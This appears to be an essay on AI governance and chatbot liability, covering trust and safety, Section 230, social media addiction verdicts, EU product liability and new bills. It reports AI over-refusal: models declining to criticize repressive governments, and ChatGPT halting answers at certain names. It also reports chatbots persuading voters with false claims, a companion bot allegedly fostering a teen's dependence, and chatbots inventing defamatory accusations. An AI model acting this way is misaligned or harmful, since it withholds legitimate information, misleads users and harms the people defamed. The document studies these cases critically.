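On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order uses the kind of images Gemini produced as an example of what it aims to prevent. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

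In late 2025, Hall objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias. That December, the White House budget office issued instructions that rely largely on documents from vendors, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. So in practice the government also depends on transparency to enforce a standard that people interpret differently.

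The order governs what the government buys and doesn't regulate what companies' chatbots say to the public. A law that did could violate the First Amendment, which, as Fisher and colleagues point out, also protects companies' decisions about moderating speech. But companies may prefer to build one model for all their customers, so the order could also affect what everyone else gets.

### Trust and safety

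Appel's second recommendation is for AI companies to copy the trust and safety practices of social media companies. Those companies hired specialist teams for particular harms, penalized repeated violations more heavily, and published reports on the threats they found. She singles out young people's wellbeing and election integrity as areas that need such work.

The public appears to accept graduated penalties. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports a survey experiment in which 2,564 people decided what to do about misleading posts and the accounts that shared them. They were more willing to suspend an account for a repeated offense or one with severe consequences, while the account holder's party made little difference. Such penalties are harder to apply to chatbot users because the offense is often a private request. A novelist and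 a criminal may ask the same question, and the company has to guess the intent from the conversation.

In December 2025, Carozza and Nossel compared AI companies' published rules with those of social media, and the AI rules looked sparse. Meta had about 80 pages of standards for its social networks but little more than three for its AI, and OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a separate and much longer document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave.

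Threat reports have carried over more easily from social media to AI. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted, since it began public reporting in February 2024, more than 40 networks that broke its rules. As with Meta's list of deceptive networks, outsiders can't tell how many OpenAI missed.

Work on wellbeing has also grown. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It consulted over 170 clinicians and reported that its changes had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%, though this doesn't show whether users were better off. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026 so that it could apply stricter settings to minors.

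*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

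The chatbots persuaded people mostly by offering facts and evidence, some of it false, and the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, and the participants had agreed to talk about politics. The results therefore show what a campaign might achieve with people willing to listen, and most voters are less willing. Kaufman and colleagues report from a randomized experiment that a model's own preferences can also make it politically persuasive.

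### Research inside companies

Appel also wants AI companies to study the effects of their products. She thinks social media companies showed the value of teams in which social scientists work alongside engineers. Such teams can see data that outsiders can't and test remedies in the product itself.

Company researchers can't necessarily publish what they find. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filings allege that a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then ended the project and withheld the result. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman argued that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better after leaving it.

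Meta's objection is reasonable, since participants always know whether they have stopped using Facebook and may report the improvement they expect. But most studies of this kind have the same problem, and other researchers could have judged how much it mattered if Meta had published the work. A company with a multidisciplinary team can still withhold its findings unless it commits to publishing them, as Meta did to the academics in its Election Study.

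OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of political bias in their own models. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, calls the studies serious and thoughtful but objects that each company used its own models as judges. A biased model may not detect its own bias, and in his research, models' ratings often differed from those of ordinary Americans. The same problem affects Fisher and colleagues' test of neutrality, in which GPT-4o both classified the answers and scored best. Human reviewers checked only a small sample, with an agreement rate of 75%.

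### Outside the United States

Appel's last recommendation is to take a more global perspective, which includes hiring local staff and supporting more languages. She cites Amnesty International's findings on Myanmar, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had ignored repeated warnings. Meta also had very few moderators who could read Burmese.

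AI companies could repeat this mistake. Carozza and Nossel note that OpenAI offers its products in more than 150 countries, but that its mental health council consisted of North Americans and one Briton. Such a council may not know how people elsewhere talk about suicide or where they could find help.

Appel cites the Christchurch Call as an example of international cooperation. In 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The governments of New Zealand and France then brought states and technology companies together to make voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. Governments rarely agree as readily about political speech, and a company that adapts to local conditions may end up adopting a government's censorship.

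Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that models developed in China refused to answer much more often than models from elsewhere, and they link this to state censorship. The problem extends beyond Chinese companies. Meta's Oversight Board tested 10 leading commercial models and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments as governments that protect free speech, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. American arguments about left and right overlook this kind of bias. Local staff would help a company notice it, but in a repressive country the government may also pressure them.

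In the September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Richer countries generally used Claude more, so companies have the least commercial reason to hire local experts where incomes are low. Similarly, Myanmar was never an important source of revenue for Facebook.

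## Who is liable for what a chatbot says

Appel says little about liability, the question of who must pay when a service causes harm. In the December 2024 preprint, Appel mentions it once, as a legally uncertain area in which generative AI and social media may differ, and proposes nothing. The abstract and lay summary of the ICML version don't mention it. The omission matters more now because American courts are handling thousands of lawsuits against social media companies, and people have begun to sue chatbot makers too.

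### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after courts had in effect punished moderation. Services that removed some offensive posts had become liable for the ones they missed, so a service that removed nothing was safer. This history appears in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. To use the law as a defense, a company has to meet three conditions:

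1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service". Almost any website or app qualifies, probably including a chatbot.
2. The lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material. Judges check this claim by claim. A supposed duty that would force the company to monitor users' posts falls under the law, but a company's own broken promise may not.
3. Someone else provided the material. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider, so a company that helps to create it can lose protection.

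Section 230 does not apply to some claims, including those involving federal crimes and intellectual property, so it does not affect the copyright suits against AI companies.

The Ninth Circuit applied the third condition in 2008 to Roommates.com, a site for people who want to share a home. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The court held that the company had helped develop this content and could not use Section 230 to defend it, but was still protected for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. Four years later the company won the case because the court found that the housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate. Even when a company cannot use Section 230, the plaintiff still has to prove that it broke the law.

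### Whether an answer is someone else's content

One row of Appel's table covers whether the medium is itself the user's conversation partner, which bears on the third condition. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, no other person provided that accusation, even though other people wrote the training data. A person defamed on Facebook can at least sue whoever wrote the post, but if Section 230 covered the chatbot's invention, there might be nobody to sue. This is a good reason to see a difference in kind between chatbots and social media, because the law assumes that another speaker exists.

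Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing in February 2023 that AI-written poems and polemics go beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected by Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, also said that year that it should not cover generative AI. These statements don't bind courts, and other lawyers disagreed. For *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed three experts with differing views. One was Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners include Meta, Google and Amazon. Miers argued that spring that the law should protect ChatGPT because it responds to what users type and draws on what others have written, much as a search engine does.

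Search engines do have this protection, even when their automatic editing misleads readers. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search preview ran his name together with text from a neighboring court case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled for Google in 2016 because every word came from someone else's page. A chatbot that quotes an article and links to it has a similar defense.

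A summary of an article is harder to classify because the claim comes from the article and the wording from the model. The company can plausibly attribute a false accusation to someone else if it was in the article, but not if the model added it. A court could therefore protect one sentence of an answer but not the next, as the Ninth Circuit did with different parts of a Roommates.com profile. Similarly, in a thread on X, the company has a strong defense for a user's post but a weak one for Grok's reply.

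### The social media addiction cases

In many recent lawsuits against social media companies, the plaintiffs avoid the third condition. They accept that users made the content and blame the product's design instead.

A Los Angeles jury accepted such a claim in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, which worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $3 million in damages plus $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's share was 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

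Meta asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl, who had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026), refused on 9 June. In her ruling, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta and Google both appealed in July.

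Meta has a point, since autoplay would hold nobody's attention if the videos were blank. But a company can offer the same videos with or without autoplay, so it makes sense to ask what the feature added. That is hard to prove for one person, because nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared on an Instagram without those features.

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing thousands of similar lawsuits, gave Section 230 more weight. She found that many of the disputed features were part of Meta's work as a publisher of other people's content, and that the law barred some of the claims about them, but she let other claims proceed. Meta appealed before trial, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to be sued at all.

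The Ninth Circuit dismissed that appeal on 10 August 2026. A party in federal court normally has to wait for the final judgment before appealing. Otherwise, as the privacy group EPIC explains, the parties could drag out a case by contesting every decision. Courts make a narrow exception for rights that a trial would destroy, such as an explicit immunity from suit. Meta relied on a line in Section 230 that says "no cause of action may be brought" under state law that conflicts with the section. The judges read this as a rule about which state laws Section 230 overrides, and they pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. They concluded that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, but did not decide whether that defense would defeat the claims against Meta.

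Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Meta can afford a long case it may eventually win, but a small service can't and may delete users' posts to avoid one. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) describes the ruling as the latest of several in which courts have weakened the law. The ruling does make some cases more expensive to defend, but judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, and a company only loses the right to appeal immediately when they don't. A chatbot maker sued in California may now also have to hand over internal documents and face a jury before an appeals court considers its Section 230 argument, even if that argument is good.

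The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland later that month and ended within about a week. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. They had accused it of deliberately making its platforms addictive to children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Meta also promised:

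- a hard cap on children's daily use, and enforced pauses
- no push notifications on weekdays during school hours
- stronger age checks and parental controls
- limits on "like" counts and on harmful material, for instance about eating disorders

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case after questioning lawyers about its details. Time limits, pauses and age checks could all work for a chatbot. But the settlement doesn't change the law, because no jury decided whether the states were right and no appeals court reviewed her ruling on which of their claims about Meta's design are barred by Section 230.

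These lawsuits do not always succeed. A California state appeals court refused to revive the negligence and nuisance claims of four school districts, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Another trial, against Meta and Snap, had reached jury selection by late 2026, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media*.

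### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known chatbot case concerns Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the app's design encouraged such dependence. Character.AI initially based its defense on the First Amendment, not Section 230.

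In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases. No jury tested Garcia's account, and Conway's ruling does not bind other judges.

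Conway's distinction between design and ideas resembles Kuhl's between design and content, but it is harder to draw for a chatbot. Instagram could turn off autoplay without changing any posts, whereas much of a chatbot's design is how it words its answers, such as whether it flatters the user, claims to be human or objects when the user wants to leave. But plaintiffs need the distinction less in chatbot cases, because social media plaintiffs use it to get around Section 230, and a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. The distinction still matters for the First Amendment, and for judges who doubt that words can be a defective product.

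State governments have also begun to take legal action over chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint, like Garcia's, makes allegations that the defendant can contest. If the case proceeds like the states' suit against Meta, it may do more to change OpenAI's product than to settle the law.

Defamation is a different kind of claim because the false words themselves are the injury. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its models generated false accusations of sexual assault against him, cited nonexistent sources for them, and continued to do so after he complained. Google responded that all language models produce false statements, and that a determined user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the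 US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 without a ruling on liability, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, although he had sued over false facts.

An earlier case shows how hard it is for plaintiffs to win even when Section 230 plays no part. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss. Public figures in the United States must also prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A company can say it didn't know what its model would write, but this defense is weaker if the model keeps repeating an error after the victim has reported it.

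### Liability in the EU

EU law draws a similar line between a company's own content and other people's. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal material from its users if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. A Munich court has ruled that Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content, even though they draw on other people's websites. On that view, Google can't claim an exemption meant for information that others provide. The American decision on O'Kroley's search preview was nearly the opposite, perhaps because an AI Overview composes new sentences and the preview didn't. Other German courts are free to disagree with Munich. If they agree, regulators could assign a service the duties of a search engine while courts treat its provider as the author of its answers.

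The revised Product Liability Directive covers physical and psychological injury. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

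The directive covers medically recognized harm to mental health, so a European family in Garcia's position could use it. It does not cover damage to reputation, so Starbuck could not. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a chatbot maker will probably argue that a dangerous answer is information. The family will reply that the defect is in the system that produced the answer.

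The directive is more helpful with the long supply chains that Wang and colleagues consider a major obstacle. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and so can a company that substantially modifies the product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Someone still has to show that the product was defective, but the victim doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

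### Old law, new bills and the risk to speech

Most of this is existing law or an update of it. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation does not mean that either company broke the law.

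The main weakness of relying on existing law is that the strongest cases tend to settle. Garcia and the states obtained money or changes, but the next plaintiff has to argue the same legal questions again. Members of Congress have proposed to answer some of them by statute:

| Bill | Introduced | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Remove the Section 230 defense from claims about generative AI |
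| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Define AI systems as products and let people and governments sue over defects |
| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks |

The first two bills would settle points that courts have left open, mostly with familiar legal concepts. The GUARD Act is closer to entirely new regulation. It would prevent some harm instead of compensating for it afterwards, but it would also require adults to prove their age.

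Critics of liability fear that it makes companies suppress lawful speech. Cope makes this argument about platforms, and chatbots provide some evidence for it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it reached certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. OpenAI did not publicly explain that block, but avoiding a lawsuit is the obvious motive. A filter like this also blocks accurate answers about Hood and anyone else with his name.

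This harm is smaller than on a social network in one respect, because no user loses a post and users can ask another chatbot the same question. But as with other chatbot moderation, users may not notice it. The risk depends on what the company is liable for. If it must pay for every false sentence, its cheapest precaution is to have the chatbot avoid subjects where it might make mistakes. The company has much less reason to do that if its duty is to fix errors that people report, or to stop a companion chatbot from pressing a child to keep chatting.
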